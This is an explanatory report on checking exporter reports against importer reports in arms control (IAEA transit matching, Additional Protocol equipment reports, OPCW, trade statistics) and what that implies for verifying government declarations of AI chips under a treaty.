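# Comparing exporter and importer declarations in arms control, and what it implies for counting AI chips

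## Why two reports of the same transfer are compared

Mirror data are two reports of the same transfer, one from the exporter and one from the importer. The term comes from trade statistics, where economists compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports. Several arms control arrangements also collect such pairs, for weapons and for the materials used to make them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and states report to it when they ship or receive that material across a border. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members declare each year how much of certain listed chemicals they traded and with which countries. Governments also report their yearly exports and imports of major arms, such as tanks and combat aircraft,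 to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary public record that dates from the early 1990s.

The same comparison might help with counting AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run AI models. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines a requirement for governments to declare these chips under an AI treaty, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts one into treaty language. If a government declared 200,000 chips, inspectors could visit the listed buildings and count the chips there. Finding all 200,000 would confirm that the declared chips exist, but it would not reveal another 50,000 in a building the government left off its list.

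Sales records are the obvious source for a second report, because so few companies supply the chips. The research group Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. If their records showed 250,000 chips going to a country that had declared 200,000, someone would have to explain the other 50,000 to inspectors. How far inspectors can rely on such a comparison depends on how often honest reports disagree and what dishonest ones look like.

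### One transfer, five possible results

In a hypothetical case, a vendor in country A ships 1,000 AI chips to a data center in country B in November, and each government later reports its trade for the calendar year to the same inspectorate.

| Result | A's export report | B's import report | Innocent reading | Worrying reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree | 1,000 | 1,000 | Both reports are accurate | Both sides repeat one false figure |
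| Both exist, quantities differ | 1,000 | 900 | One crate arrived in January | Someone diverted 100 chips on the way, or B is hiding them |
| Only the exporter reports | 1,000 | None | B's rules exempt this kind of import | B is concealing the import, or the chips went elsewhere |
| Only the importer reports | None | 1,000 | The vendor forgot to file | The vendor evaded A's export controls |
| Neither reports | None | None | The shipment is too small for either side's rules | Both sides are concealing it |

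A regime has to decide how large a difference counts as a discrepancy. The OPCW's rule, as the Stimson Center describes it in *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), uses the declaration threshold, the quantity above which a state must declare its trade in a chemical. There is a discrepancy if one state declares a transfer above the threshold and its partner declares none, or if both declare it and their figures differ by more than the threshold. If an inspectorate applied the same rule to chips with a threshold of 150, it would treat declarations of 1,000 and 900 chips as a match.

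Discrepancies are common in ordinary trade. Harvard Growth Lab's *When Numbers Diverge* gives the example of a country that reported exports of $603 million to a partner, while the partner reported imports of $1.1 billion, 82 percent more. Arms control regimes mostly count kilograms or items, which avoids discrepancies caused by prices and freight charges but leaves most of the other causes. For example, goods may sit in a customs warehouse for months, so the two countries can record them in different years. UN Comtrade (2019) lists this among several causes in its *Guidelines on Analyzing and Reducing Bilateral Asymmetry*.

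Resale causes more trouble than warehousing. The OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026) treats re-exports as the largest source of distortion in goods statistics. Under Canada's conventions, set out in Statistics Canada's *Reference Guide to Canadian International Merchandise Trade Statistics* (2025), exporters name the last destination they know of, while statisticians attribute imports to the country that made the goods. Suppose countries A, B and C all follow these conventions. A vendor in A sells goods made there to a distributor in C, knowing of no further destination, and the distributor resells them to a buyer in B. A reports an export to C, C reports an export to B, and B reports an import from A. B's import from A then has no matching export, and C's export to B has no matching import, even though every official filled in the form correctly. AI chips are exposed to this problem because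 many reach their users through server builders, distributors and a scattered network of small resellers, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes.

The rules also differ in smaller ways. British statisticians leave out goods on hire or operational lease for less than two years, according to the UK government's *Reasons for trade in goods asymmetries*, whereas Canada's cut-off for temporary trade is one year. Under these rules, servers that a British firm leased to a Canadian firm for 18 months would appear in Canada's import figures but not in Britain's export figures.

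Exporters sometimes fail to file. Before 1990 the United States compiled its figures for exports to Canada mostly from paper forms, and it sometimes relied on truckers to drop them in a box at the border. *Successfully Sharing Foreign Trade Data* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2013) estimates that these figures understated US exports to Canada by more than 20 percent. Customs services tend to watch imports more closely than exports because they collect duty on them. In arms control, the import record can be the less reliable one, because a state that wants a secret stockpile has a reason to omit its imports, while the exporting government may hold a license file on the same goods.

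Comparing the two reports does not show whether a discrepancy has an innocent cause. The gap is 100 chips whether the crate arrived in January or B's army drove it away in December. An inspectorate can use the comparison to decide where to ask questions, but resolving the discrepancy requires reconciliation, which means explaining the difference and correcting whichever report is wrong.

If neither side reports a transfer, the inspectorate has no discrepancy to investigate, and a shipment that both sides concealed looks exactly like one that never took place. Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many transfers are missing from both lists. Suppose both governments report the same 80 transfers, A alone reports 12 more, and B alone reports another 10. B reported 80 of the 92 transfers on A's list, or 87 percent. If B also reported 87 percent of the transfers that A missed, then its 10 extra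 reports imply that one or two transfers escaped both. But the estimate assumes that the two governments' omissions are independent, and smuggling breaks that assumption, because a person who hides a shipment from one customs service usually has reason to hide it from the other.

### Match rates and their denominators

The match rate is the share of comparable transfers on which both reports agree, so it depends on which transfers count as comparable. Suppose both sides reported 60 of 100 transfers and agreed on 54, and only one side reported the other 40. An analyst who counts only transfers with two reports gets a match rate of 90 percent, while one who also counts the one-sided reports gets 54 percent.

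Published match rates vary with the denominator. According to the Stimson Center, states declared 1,603 transfers of the relevant chemicals for 2019. Of these, 817 were above the declaration threshold, and 581 of those 817 showed discrepancies. The match rate is therefore 29 percent of the transfers above the threshold, or 64 percent of all transfers if every smaller one is counted as a match. A rate by number of transfers can also differ greatly from a rate by quantity, since one large shipment may outweigh dozens of small ones. All of these rates leave out transfers that neither side reported.

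### Why agreement is not proof

Canadian and US figures for trade between the two countries match largely because each country uses the other's import records as its own export figures. They have done this since the statistics for January 1990. The exchange sharply reduced the problem of missing export forms, but it also eliminated the second report. A match between the published figures is now evidence only that the data were copied correctly.

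The same thing could easily happen with chips. If a ministry fills in its declaration from the vendor's invoice, its figure will match the vendor's even if the boxes hold a different number of chips. Nuclear accounting guards against this by having the receiver measure the material. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines the shipper/receiver difference as the gap between the quantity the shipper stated and the quantity the receiver measured. If the shipper states that a drum holds 100 kg of uranium oxide and the receiver measures 95 kg, the difference is 5 kg, but it would be reported as zero if the receiver had copied the label.

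Buyers and sellers can also collude to hide where the goods went by filing matching false reports. Avellar and Grunewald warn that companies can forge export documents and conceal information behind obscure corporate structures, and they expect document checks alone to be useful only against actors of low to moderate sophistication.

Two honest parties may both miss the same thing. If A reports sending 1,000 chips to C, and C reports receiving 1,000 chips from A, the reports are true and match exactly, but the chips may be in B a month later. Statistics Canada acknowledges that it cannot tell to what extent the destinations in its export figures are the final ones. Two governments that use the same declaration threshold will also both miss a buyer who splits a large order into many orders below the threshold.

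So a match is worth more when the two reports come from people who had different sources of information and different interests.

### Flows and stocks

Trade reports describe flows, the quantities that cross a border in some period. A national declaration of AI chips would describe a stock, the quantity that a country holds on a given day. A simple identity links them:

**stock = domestic production + imports − exports − losses and retirements, summed over time**

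The sum has to start from a date when the country had no chips, or from a stock that somebody has already verified. Suppose B starts with none. Over three years it imports 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 chips, makes 500 at home, resells 400 abroad and scraps 100. It should then hold 10,000. If it declares 9,000, the missing 1,000 need an explanation. But if B also made 2,000 chips that nobody outside knows about, it holds 12,000, and a declaration of 10,000 will still agree with the foreign sales records.

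The IAEA runs this calculation for every area in which a state keeps nuclear material. The book inventory is the last physical count plus all recorded increases and minus all recorded decreases. The agency calls the difference between the book inventory and the new physical count "material unaccounted for":

**MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE**

Here PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the increases, Y the decreases, and PE the physical inventory at the end. Where operators handle powders and liquids, the IAEA expects a result other than zero, because no measurement is exact. Where the material stays in separate, countable items, such as fuel assemblies, the result should be zero, and anything else indicates a problem, perhaps only a bookkeeping mistake. Chips are countable items, so in principle a chip account should balance exactly, which is a stricter standard than a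 uranium processing plant could meet.

Adding up flows mostly cancels timing differences, because the crate that B missed in December turns up in its January figures. But an import that B leaves out in the first year is still missing from the total in the third, unless the chips have since left the country or worn out. Timing still matters at the closing date, especially for chips, because sales are growing so fast. Epoch AI notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all AI computing power even if no chip ever wore out, and that delivered chips may wait some time before anyone installs them. The growth also makes old sales records matter less than recent ones, and Epoch AI thinks that retirements have probably had only a small effect on the total so far.

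Vendor sales supply only the imports term of the identity, and only if the buyer's country is where the chips ended up. US government records have the same limitation. Avellar and Grunewald point out that license applications and export filings capture cumulative shipments, not what a site holds today.

### Correctness and completeness

Inspectors check that a declaration is correct, meaning that the things in it exist as described, in the stated amounts and places, and that it is complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing the state had a duty to declare. Counting the 200,000 chips at the listed sites tests correctness, but it cannot find the 50,000 in the unlisted building, which make the declaration incomplete.

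The IAEA learned from Iraq that checking whether a state's declarations are correct does not establish whether they are complete. The agency historically began by verifying that a state's first report was correct. Then in 1991 inspectors uncovered a covert nuclear weapons program in Iraq, which already had a safeguards agreement with the agency. In 1995, according to a U.S. Department of Energy timeline (2021), the agency's governing board reaffirmed that safeguards on a state's nuclear material should verify that its declarations are both correct and complete.

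Mirror data help show whether a state's declaration is complete because the exporter's report comes from outside that state. A government that leaves a building off its own list has much less control over a foreign vendor's records, and an export report with no matching import is one of the few direct signs that something is missing. This works only if the goods had a foreign supplier and that supplier recorded the right destination. Otherwise, inspectors depend heavily on the state itself. The IAEA has written that nobody can deal effectively with completeness without a high level of co-operation from the state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* similarly acknowledges that gathering chips into declared sites may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own search for them.

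South Africa shows what inspectors do when foreign records cannot settle whether a country's declaration is complete. It had built nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and melted the material into ingots. It presented these to the IAEA as part of its initial inventory, some hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium in a safe. According to an insider's account published by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, the agency's difficulty was certifying that nothing was missing. Weighing the ingots could not establish that, and because South Africa had its own enrichment plants, there was no exporter's report to compare with the declaration. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, brought in the agency's enrichment specialists to work out how much the plants had produced.

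## Nuclear material: how the IAEA pairs shipments with receipts

When nuclear material crosses a border, the exporting and importing states normally both report it to the IAEA, and the agency tries to pair each reported shipment with a reported receipt, a process called transit matching. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, reports that the agency's software can automatically pair about 95 percent of transfers within countries but only about 25 percent of transfers between them. When the software cannot recognize two entries as the same transfer, the agency's staff try to pair them by hand, so a failed automatic match is not yet a discrepancy.

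### What each state reports

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, covering all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153, sets out the standard terms. Under these terms, a state divides its nuclear sites into material balance areas, where operators can measure everything that enters or leaves. The state must send the IAEA an inventory change report each time material moves in or out of an area.

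The report lists the material by batch, a portion that the operator accounts for as one unit. For each batch, the state identifies the material and gives the weight of each element and, where relevant, the isotopic composition of uranium and plutonium. Plutonium and enriched uranium are listed in grams, and natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium in kilograms. The state also gives the date of the change, the area that shipped the batch, and the area or other recipient that received it, so each side's report of a transfer names the other side.

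The report is due within 30 days after the end of the month in which the change took place. *Nuclear Safeguards Reporting System Requirements Specification* (Cain, Kovacic and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a change on June 17, 2014, which the state had to report by July 30. A regional authority, such as Euratom in the European Union, has 60 days.

Larger transfers also require advance notice. The threshold is one effective kilogram, a unit that gives more weight to uranium the more highly enriched it is. For plutonium, an effective kilogram is an ordinary kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the formula is:

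**effective kilograms = kilograms of uranium × enrichment²**

One effective kilogram equals 625 kg of uranium at 4 percent enrichment, a typical level for reactor fuel, or about 1.2 kg at 90 percent. The exporting state must normally notify the IAEA at least two weeks before anyone prepares the material for shipping, and the importing state must do so no later than the day it takes responsibility for the material. Inspectors can then measure and seal the material before it leaves and check it again when the recipient unpacks it, but they must not delay the shipment or the unpacking. Shipments to the same state within three months count together, so an exporter can avoid giving notice by splitting a large order only if it spreads the shipments over a longer period.

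The standard terms also determine which state is responsible for material in transit. The exporting state remains responsible until the importing state takes over, which must happen by the time the material reaches its destination. A country that the material only passes through is not responsible for it, which avoids some of the confusion that intermediate countries cause in trade statistics.

Reporting duties are lighter for uranium and thorium that are not yet pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. The exporting state must report the quantity, composition and destination only if the material is going to a state without nuclear weapons. The importing state must report the quantity and composition. Neither has to report material traded for specifically non-nuclear purposes. Some transfers will therefore have only one report or none, even if every state follows the rules.

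### Filling the gap on the supplier side

Comprehensive safeguards agreements apply only to states without nuclear weapons, so they did not require the NPT's five recognized nuclear-weapon states to report their exports, although some of them were major suppliers. *Enhancing Transit Matching Outcomes Using Objective Data Analytics* (Dessaules, Meehan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the United States alone has exported more than 380,000 metric tons of nuclear material to over 45 countries since the mid-1950s. If a country bought uranium from a nuclear-weapon state and left it out of its reports, the IAEA had no supplier's report under these agreements that would reveal the omission.

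The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union agreed to fill the gap in letters dated July 10, 1974, which the IAEA published as INFCIRC/207, *Notification to the Agency of Exports and Imports of Nuclear Material*. France made the same commitment in February 1984 and China in November 1991, the same year Iran imported uranium without reporting it. The commitments cover exports to states without nuclear weapons, and imports of material that had been under safeguards in the state that sent it. Goodman and Stern write in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* that these commitments made it possible to check, through transit matching, whether states without nuclear weapons had declared all their material.

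Supplier reporting is still uneven. Goodman and Stern note that all five states later made their commitments legally binding through their own safeguards agreements. Yet Gilligan and colleagues describe the reporting as voluntary in 2016 and found that nuclear-weapon states applied INFCIRC/207 in different ways. A shipper may choose to report a transfer that the receiver does not. The reports may also lack fields that other states must fill in, leaving the software less to compare. A binding commitment does little to help matching if each state can interpret for itself what it must report.

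### How the matching works

The IAEA receives reports of about 900,000 nuclear material transactions a year, of which about 500,000 are domestic or foreign transfers. The rest, such as plutonium production in a reactor or the loss of material in an accident, involve only one party, so there is no second report to match.

The reports arrive in one of two formats. The older one, from the early 1970s, has fixed-length fields and follows the layout of an 80-column punch card. The newer one has labelled fields of variable length and works only electronically. Each state uses a single format, so an exporter and an importer may use different ones. Cain and colleagues explain that both formats identify an entry by its material balance area, report number and entry number. But each area numbers its own reports from 1 upwards, so these numbers do not link a shipment to its receipt.

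The software therefore has to recognize a pair from what the entries contain. A prototype from PNNL illustrates one way to do this. Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues (2019), in *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype*, first required two entries to agree on the batch name, the element and the material balance areas. A pair that passed received a score:

**match score = 1 − weight penalty − date penalty − item-count penalty**

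The program penalized larger differences between the entries more heavily, but it could ignore small ones. It initially allowed 60 days between shipment and receipt. The program counted a pair that scored below a set threshold as a partial match, and the analyst could see which penalty had lowered the score. These rules come from the prototype, not the IAEA, and Frazar and colleagues used simulated records.

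IAEA staff then review the entries that the software could not pair. A shipment may have several receipts because the recipient divided the batch on arrival, several shipments may share one receipt, or several shipments may match several receipts. An analyst may be able to see that three receipts of 500 kg belong to one shipment of 1,500 kg, where a program that compares entries one by one would find no match.

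If the staff cannot find a partner either, the IAEA asks the states. It lists unmatched transfers in two regular documents, the Quarterly Import Communication and the Semi-Annual Statement. The national authority is supposed to check with the plant concerned, send an explanation, and correct its report if it was wrong. The IAEA's standard terms require a state to clarify any report on request, as far as is relevant to safeguards. The agency can also follow up through its inspections. If it considers the state's explanations inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, but it must consult the state first and needs its agreement for access to any additional places. In an urgent case, the agency's governing board can call on the state to act without delay.

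### What happens when the weights differ

A shipper/receiver difference need not prevent a match, because the receiver is supposed to report the receipt at the shipper's weight and its own measurement as a separate adjustment.

Suppose a plant has 400 kg of uranium on its books and receives a batch that the shipper reported as 100 kg. The plant first reports a receipt matching the shipper's figure of 100 kg, which raises its book inventory to 500 kg. It then measures the batch, finds 95 kg, and reports a shipper/receiver difference of 5 kg, which lowers the book inventory to 495 kg. If the next physical count is also 495 kg, the plant has no material unaccounted for. Without the adjustment, the missing 5 kg would look like a loss inside the receiving plant instead of a problem with the transfer.

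This separates whether the batch arrived from how much was in it. The receiver deliberately copies the shipper's weight, so only the receiver's own measurement is independent evidence of the quantity. The standard terms require each state to have procedures for reviewing differences between the shipper's figure and the receiver's measurement, and inspectors may check the possible causes during routine inspections.

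### Two true reports that fail to match

In this hypothetical case, a plant in country A sends one cylinder of low-enriched uranium to a fuel factory in country B. Everyone involved is honest, and every entry is true.

| Field | Shipment reported by A | Receipt reported by B | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 28 | May 19 | The voyage took 52 days |
| Batch name | LEU-0417 | C-88123 | The factory uses its own batch names |
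| Shipper | Area AAB2 | Area AAB2 | None |
| Recipient | Fuel factory in B | Area BBF1 | A's plant did not have the factory's area code |
| Uranium | 1,500,000 g | 1,499,200 g | The factory entered its own measurement |
| Report due | April 30 | June 30 | Each deadline follows the month of the change |

A's report may reach the IAEA two months before B's, and until B's arrives, only A has reported the transfer, even though nobody is late. When B's report arrives, a program that requires identical batch names will reject the pair. Relaxing that rule would help only if the plant in A shipped few cylinders. If the plant sent the factory 20 similar cylinders that spring, several could fit the receipt equally well.

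The number painted on the cylinder would show which receipt matches which shipment, but states do not have to report it. Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg (2015) therefore proposed linking cylinder numbers to batch names in *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness*. The IAEA already encourages receivers to report the shipper's batch name alongside their own, with what Whitaker and colleagues call varying levels of success.

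In the invented case, the IAEA asks B about the receipt. B's authority calls the factory, which looks up the cylinder and finds that C-88123 is the batch A called LEU-0417. B corrects the receipt to the shipper's batch name and weight, and reports the 800 grams as a shipper/receiver difference. The factory can still use its own batch name, because the reporting rules allow renaming in a separate entry. No uranium was missing, and B's only mistake was not following the conventions that make matching easy.

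If both plants had been in country A, the problem might never have reached the IAEA. One authority would have received both reports in the same format, and could have required both plants to use the same codes. It could also have compared the shipment with the receipt and called the factory before sending anything to the IAEA. Gilligan and colleagues recommend that national authorities run this check on domestic transfers.

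But domestic matches are weaker evidence, because a government that wanted to hide material could alter both reports before the IAEA saw either.

### The Oak Ridge study

Gilligan and colleagues based their recommendations on a two-day meeting in February 2016 with ten invited participants from the United States, Japan, Canada, Euratom and the IAEA. The participants described their own reporting procedures and then worked through case studies about a fictional state called Neptune. In one, Neptune reports an export, and the IAEA replies that the code given for the foreign recipient belongs to a decommissioned plant. In another, Neptune reports an export and learns two weeks later that the ship had mechanical trouble and came back without delivering anything, so the export report has no matching receipt.

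The participants pointed to several other causes. Receivers fail to use the shipper's batch names and weights. Plants describe the same material with different codes. Some states still lack effective software or send reports on paper, and some reporting staff have too little training. The participants also wanted the IAEA to conclude more facility attachments, the documents that specify how the reporting rules apply to a particular plant, so that more plants would report in the same way.

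*Transit Matching for International Safeguards* (Gilligan, Oakberg and Whitaker, 2014), an earlier Oak Ridge study, listed the level of effort and timeliness among the main challenges. The 2016 study concluded that inaccurate reporting hindered matching more than late reporting did. That conclusion deserves weight because it comes from people who do the work. But the study did not count the causes in a sample of failed matches, so it cannot show how much the 25 percent would rise if, say, every receiver used the shipper's batch name. The participants also came from places with large, experienced nuclear bureaucracies, and a state with one small reactor may have different problems.

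The study also does not divide the 500,000 transfers into domestic and foreign ones, so an overall rate cannot be calculated. If a tenth of them were foreign, the software would leave 22,500 domestic transfers and 37,500 foreign ones for the staff, or 60,000 in all. Foreign transfers would make up most of the manual work if they were more than about 6 percent of the total.

There seem to be no newer published figures. Frazar and colleagues gave the same 95 and 25 percent in 2019, but took those figures from an earlier PNNL report. The rates are therefore about ten years old, and better software or reporting may have changed them since.

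### Transfers that stay open

The more important number for an inspectorate is how many transfers remain unmatched after its staff have finished and the states have replied. Gilligan and colleagues don't give this number, but they write that national authorities should not accept transfers staying unmatched "for months, years, or even decades", which suggests that some have. Old cases are harder to resolve, partly because staff leave and records are lost. The standard terms require states to keep their accounting records for only five years.

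Confidentiality slows the matching. The IAEA is not allowed to pass one state's information to another, so it can tell B that a receipt has no matching shipment, but it cannot send B a copy of A's report. The same restriction limited Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's prototype. The software could find matches only if every national authority could read the others' records, which Frazar and colleagues considered unfeasible under the present safeguards system.

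Gilligan and colleagues suggest ways around this. The IAEA could tell states more precisely what kind of problem it has found, such as a wrong facility code or a missing batch name. National authorities could also contact their main trading partners directly, or agree to notify each other of shipments and confirm receipts. A secure web portal could carry these messages. The participants thought even a permanent e-mail address for matching questions would help, because queries could still reach the right office after an official changed jobs.

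Direct contact has a drawback that the study does not discuss. If B's authority can see A's report before filing its own, an honest official will make fewer mistakes, but a dishonest one will know which imports the IAEA can already see. An inspectorate could limit this risk by collecting both original reports before the states compare them. It would also have to keep the originals, so that later corrections did not erase what each state first reported.

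The results of transit matching feed into the IAEA's evaluation of each state. Relevant issues also appear in the Safeguards Implementation Report, the agency's yearly account of its safeguards work. In 2016, including statistics on unmatched transfers in that report was only a proposal. Gilligan and colleagues thought that listing them by country would push governments to prioritize the problem, but that the IAEA would first have to decide what the statistics should include and whether it could handle the manual matching. Those decisions would matter to the listed countries, because a simple count would not distinguish a mismatch caused by a factory's private batch names from a concealed import.

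## Nuclear equipment: export reports under the Additional Protocol

Under the Additional Protocol, a state reports every export of nuclear equipment to the IAEA, but the importing state reports the transfer only if the agency asks. Most transfers therefore produce one report instead of the pair that transit matching needs. The protocol is an optional addition to a state's safeguards agreement that expands what the state reports and where inspectors may go. The IAEA's governing board approved the standard text in May 1997. By the end of 2017, 127 states without nuclear weapons were applying it, according to Rockwood's *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (2018).

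Reports on equipment can reveal nuclear activity that reports on nuclear material cannot. A country that mines its own uranium has no foreign supplier to report a shipment, but it may still have to buy enrichment equipment abroad.

### What the exporter reports

Article 2.a.(ix) of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) requires a state to report each export of an item listed in Annex II, including what the item is, the quantity, where in the receiving state the buyer intends to use it, and the date of export. If the IAEA specifically requests it, the importing state must confirm this information.

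Annex II lists equipment and non-nuclear materials for reactors and for plants that convert or enrich uranium, make fuel, reprocess spent fuel or produce heavy water. Many entries cover only items "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2022) gives the example of a reactor pressure vessel. The list includes metal vessels built to hold a reactor core but not other metal vessels.

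Under Article 3, export reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter, and an importing state has 60 days to answer an IAEA request. If a shipment left on January 2, the IAEA might not hear of it until May 30. Even if the agency queried it the same day, the importing state would have until July 29 to reply, almost seven months after the goods left. If the shipment had been nuclear material, the exporter's report would have been due by March 2.

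The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) are much more detailed than the protocol. They are not binding, but nearly all states that had reported by 2004 had followed them. An exporter should give, as appropriate, the item's dimensions, material, manufacturer and serial number, and the name and address of the organization that will use it. In one sample report, the fictional state of Ruritania exports three copper vapor lasers and lists their serial numbers. An inspector who later found a laser in a foreign laboratory could check whether it was one of the three.

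A state that exported nothing in a quarter should still file a report marked "Nothing to declare". Otherwise, the IAEA could not tell whether the state had no exports or had failed to report.

### What one-sided reporting saves and loses

The rule saves a lot of paperwork. Suppose states export Annex II items 400 times in a quarter, and the IAEA asks importers about 20 of the shipments. The agency then receives 420 entries. If importers also reported every transfer, it would receive 800 and have to pair them, with the same problems over dates and names that arise for nuclear material.

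Importing governments save less than this suggests, because they must still be able to trace an import when the IAEA asks about it. According to Goodman and Stern, Hans Blix similarly said in 1997 that the protocol would oblige states to have some mechanism of export control, if only to know which items were entering or leaving the country.

The main drawback is that the IAEA can't routinely check an exporter's report against an importer's. If an exporter leaves out a shipment, by mistake or on purpose, no import report reveals the omission, and the IAEA has no reported shipment to ask about.

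A confirmation is also weaker evidence than an independent report, because the importing state sees the exporter's figures before it answers. When the IAEA asks about a shipment, it names the exporting country and passes on the description, quantity and destination. If the exporter reported 24 reactor control rods but shipped 30, a dishonest importer could confirm 24 and hide the other six. The IAEA could withhold the quantity, but it would still have to describe the shipment well enough for the importer to find it.

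### From a company's form to the IAEA

In the United States, the company that sells the equipment makes the first report. Suppose a US manufacturer ships 24 control rods to a reactor in country B on February 10. Under *§ 110.54 Reporting requirements* in the eCFR (the US government's online code of regulations), it has to report the export by April 15 to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department.

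The company describes each export on a separate *Form AP-13* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and a company official certifies that the information is true and complete. BIS compiles the US declaration from these reports. Under the protocol's standard terms, the declaration would be due by May 30, which leaves the government 45 days to check the forms and request any that are missing.

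If the IAEA asks B to confirm the import, B's government will probably have to ask the reactor's operator. In the US, for example, the eCFR's *§ 783.1 Reporting requirements* gives an importer 30 calendar days to reply after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notifies it of an IAEA request. The importer describes the import on BIS's *Form AP-14* and adds separate forms for certification and contact details.

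| Information | Export form (AP-13) | Import form (AP-14) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of item | Annex II paragraph number | Annex II paragraph number |
| Description | Dimensions, capacity, material, serial or model numbers, manufacturer | Brief description |
| Quantity | Number of items, or weight | No separate field |
| Place | Name and address of the importing organization | Building and, where useful, room |
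| Date | Date of export | Date of receipt, or "not received" |

The import form has no separate field for quantity, although the IAEA's format includes one. A company that received only 20 of 24 rods could explain this in a space for further information, but if it filled in only the basic fields, it would confirm that rods had arrived without stating how many. BIS could fix this by adding one line to the form.

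The reporting does not seem to take much time. The US government's *Draft Handbook for Locations* (2008) estimated that about 129 respondents would spend 3,357 hours a year on all their reports under the protocol, or roughly 26 hours each. Participants in Rockwood's survey of 20 states and Euratom did describe extra work in the early stages, including new legislation and training, but they thought the benefits outweighed the difficulties. One side benefit was better control of exports and imports. All of them had already joined, though, so the survey cannot show how states outside the protocol would judge the burden.

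The Bureau of Industry and Security's rules do not apply to locations of the Energy, Defense and State Departments or the CIA, according to its *U.S. Additional Protocol* page. Any exports from those locations would have to be reported for the US declaration some other way.

This chain is the closest nuclear parallel to checking a country's chip declaration against vendors' sales records. In both cases, a seller records what it shipped and where, and an inspectorate compares that record with what the buyer's government declared. But the US declaration repeats the seller's figures, so an independent check has to come from the buyer or a third party's records.

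### How analysts check the reports

Analysts in the IAEA's safeguards department compare states' export reports with import reports. Goodman and Stern write that these comparisons, together with transit matching, have helped detect anomalies, but do not say in how many cases.

The analysts can also compare an export that no importer has confirmed with the receiving state's declared nuclear program. If a state reports selling 34 tonnes of nuclear-grade graphite to a country that has declared no use for it, the export report alone is enough to raise a question. The analysis may show that a state is buying or making more than its declared nuclear activities need (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023, *Panel Discussion*).

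Open trade data partly make up for the missing import reports. If several reliable trade sources indicate a nuclear-related export that the exporting state did not report, the IAEA has an inconsistency to pursue. Companies can also tell the agency about suspicious purchase attempts through its voluntary Procurement Outreach Programme. Trade data are usually much less precise than export reports, however. A customs category may combine a specialized nuclear pump with thousands of ordinary ones, and the figures have the same problems with re-exports and timing as other trade statistics. IAEA analysts therefore review each source separately before weighing them together by reliability and detail.

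Analysts can also use dates from export reports and other procurement data to build a timeline of a state's activities, which has sometimes allowed them to determine when an activity started or stopped. In some cases, according to Goodman and Stern, the timeline contradicted other information the IAEA had received.

The protocol also provides some information about domestic production, which foreign sales records do not cover. Annex I lists 15 activities, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes or reactor control rods. Each year, a state must update its description of the scale of operations at every location where these activities take place. The description is not a count of items made, so analysts cannot add it to imports to calculate the state's stock. But it would help them notice a country that makes far more rotor tubes than its declared enrichment plants could use.

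### From a question to a visit

When the reports are inconsistent, the IAEA can write to the state under Article 2.c to request "amplifications or clarifications" of anything the state has reported, as far as they are relevant to safeguards. Article 3 sets no deadline for the answer. In the United States, BIS passes the request to the company concerned, which has 15 calendar days to reply.

The IAEA can also write to a state under Article 4.d, which covers a "question or inconsistency". It must give the state an opportunity to resolve the matter before requesting a visit, unless the delay would defeat the visit's purpose. Either way, it cannot draw a conclusion until the state has had that opportunity.

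If letters do not settle the matter, the IAEA can request complementary access, a visit under the protocol to places that routine inspections may not cover. It must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice and state its reasons. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site, two hours' notice can be enough to visit another part of the site. The state may restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, as long as they can still resolve the question. The IAEA must report the results to the state within 30 days of establishing them.

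Inspectors at a place where a state has confirmed an import may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and examine relevant production and shipping records. A delivery note might list the quantity and serial numbers that the buyer never had to report. The IAEA can therefore sometimes obtain a second record of the transfer, but only for the few shipments it investigates this far.

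The importing state's answer affects where inspectors can go. If the state confirms the import, it identifies a location, and Article 5.b allows the IAEA to request access there. The IAEA therefore wants confirmations specific enough to support a visit. If the state answers "not received", it identifies no location. The agency can still choose one under Article 5.c, but unless that location is on a declared nuclear site, inspectors have to start with environmental samples. They can look around or use radiation detectors only if the samples do not resolve the question. Centrifuge parts that have never touched uranium would leave no traces of it to sample.

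A state with something to hide may therefore prefer to deny that the goods arrived. But the denial would contradict the exporter's report, and the IAEA could also ask the exporting state for clarification.

### Recipients without a protocol

Export reports are especially useful when the recipient reports little itself. Sevini and colleagues noted in 2023 that about a quarter of the states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had no Additional Protocol in force, including a couple with substantial fuel cycle activities. If a state with a protocol sells enrichment equipment to one without, the seller must still report the sale, so the IAEA learns of a purchase the buyer had no duty to report under Article 2.a.(ix). Goodman and Stern add that the reports help with states that have small quantities protocols, which reduce the reporting duties of states with little or no nuclear material.

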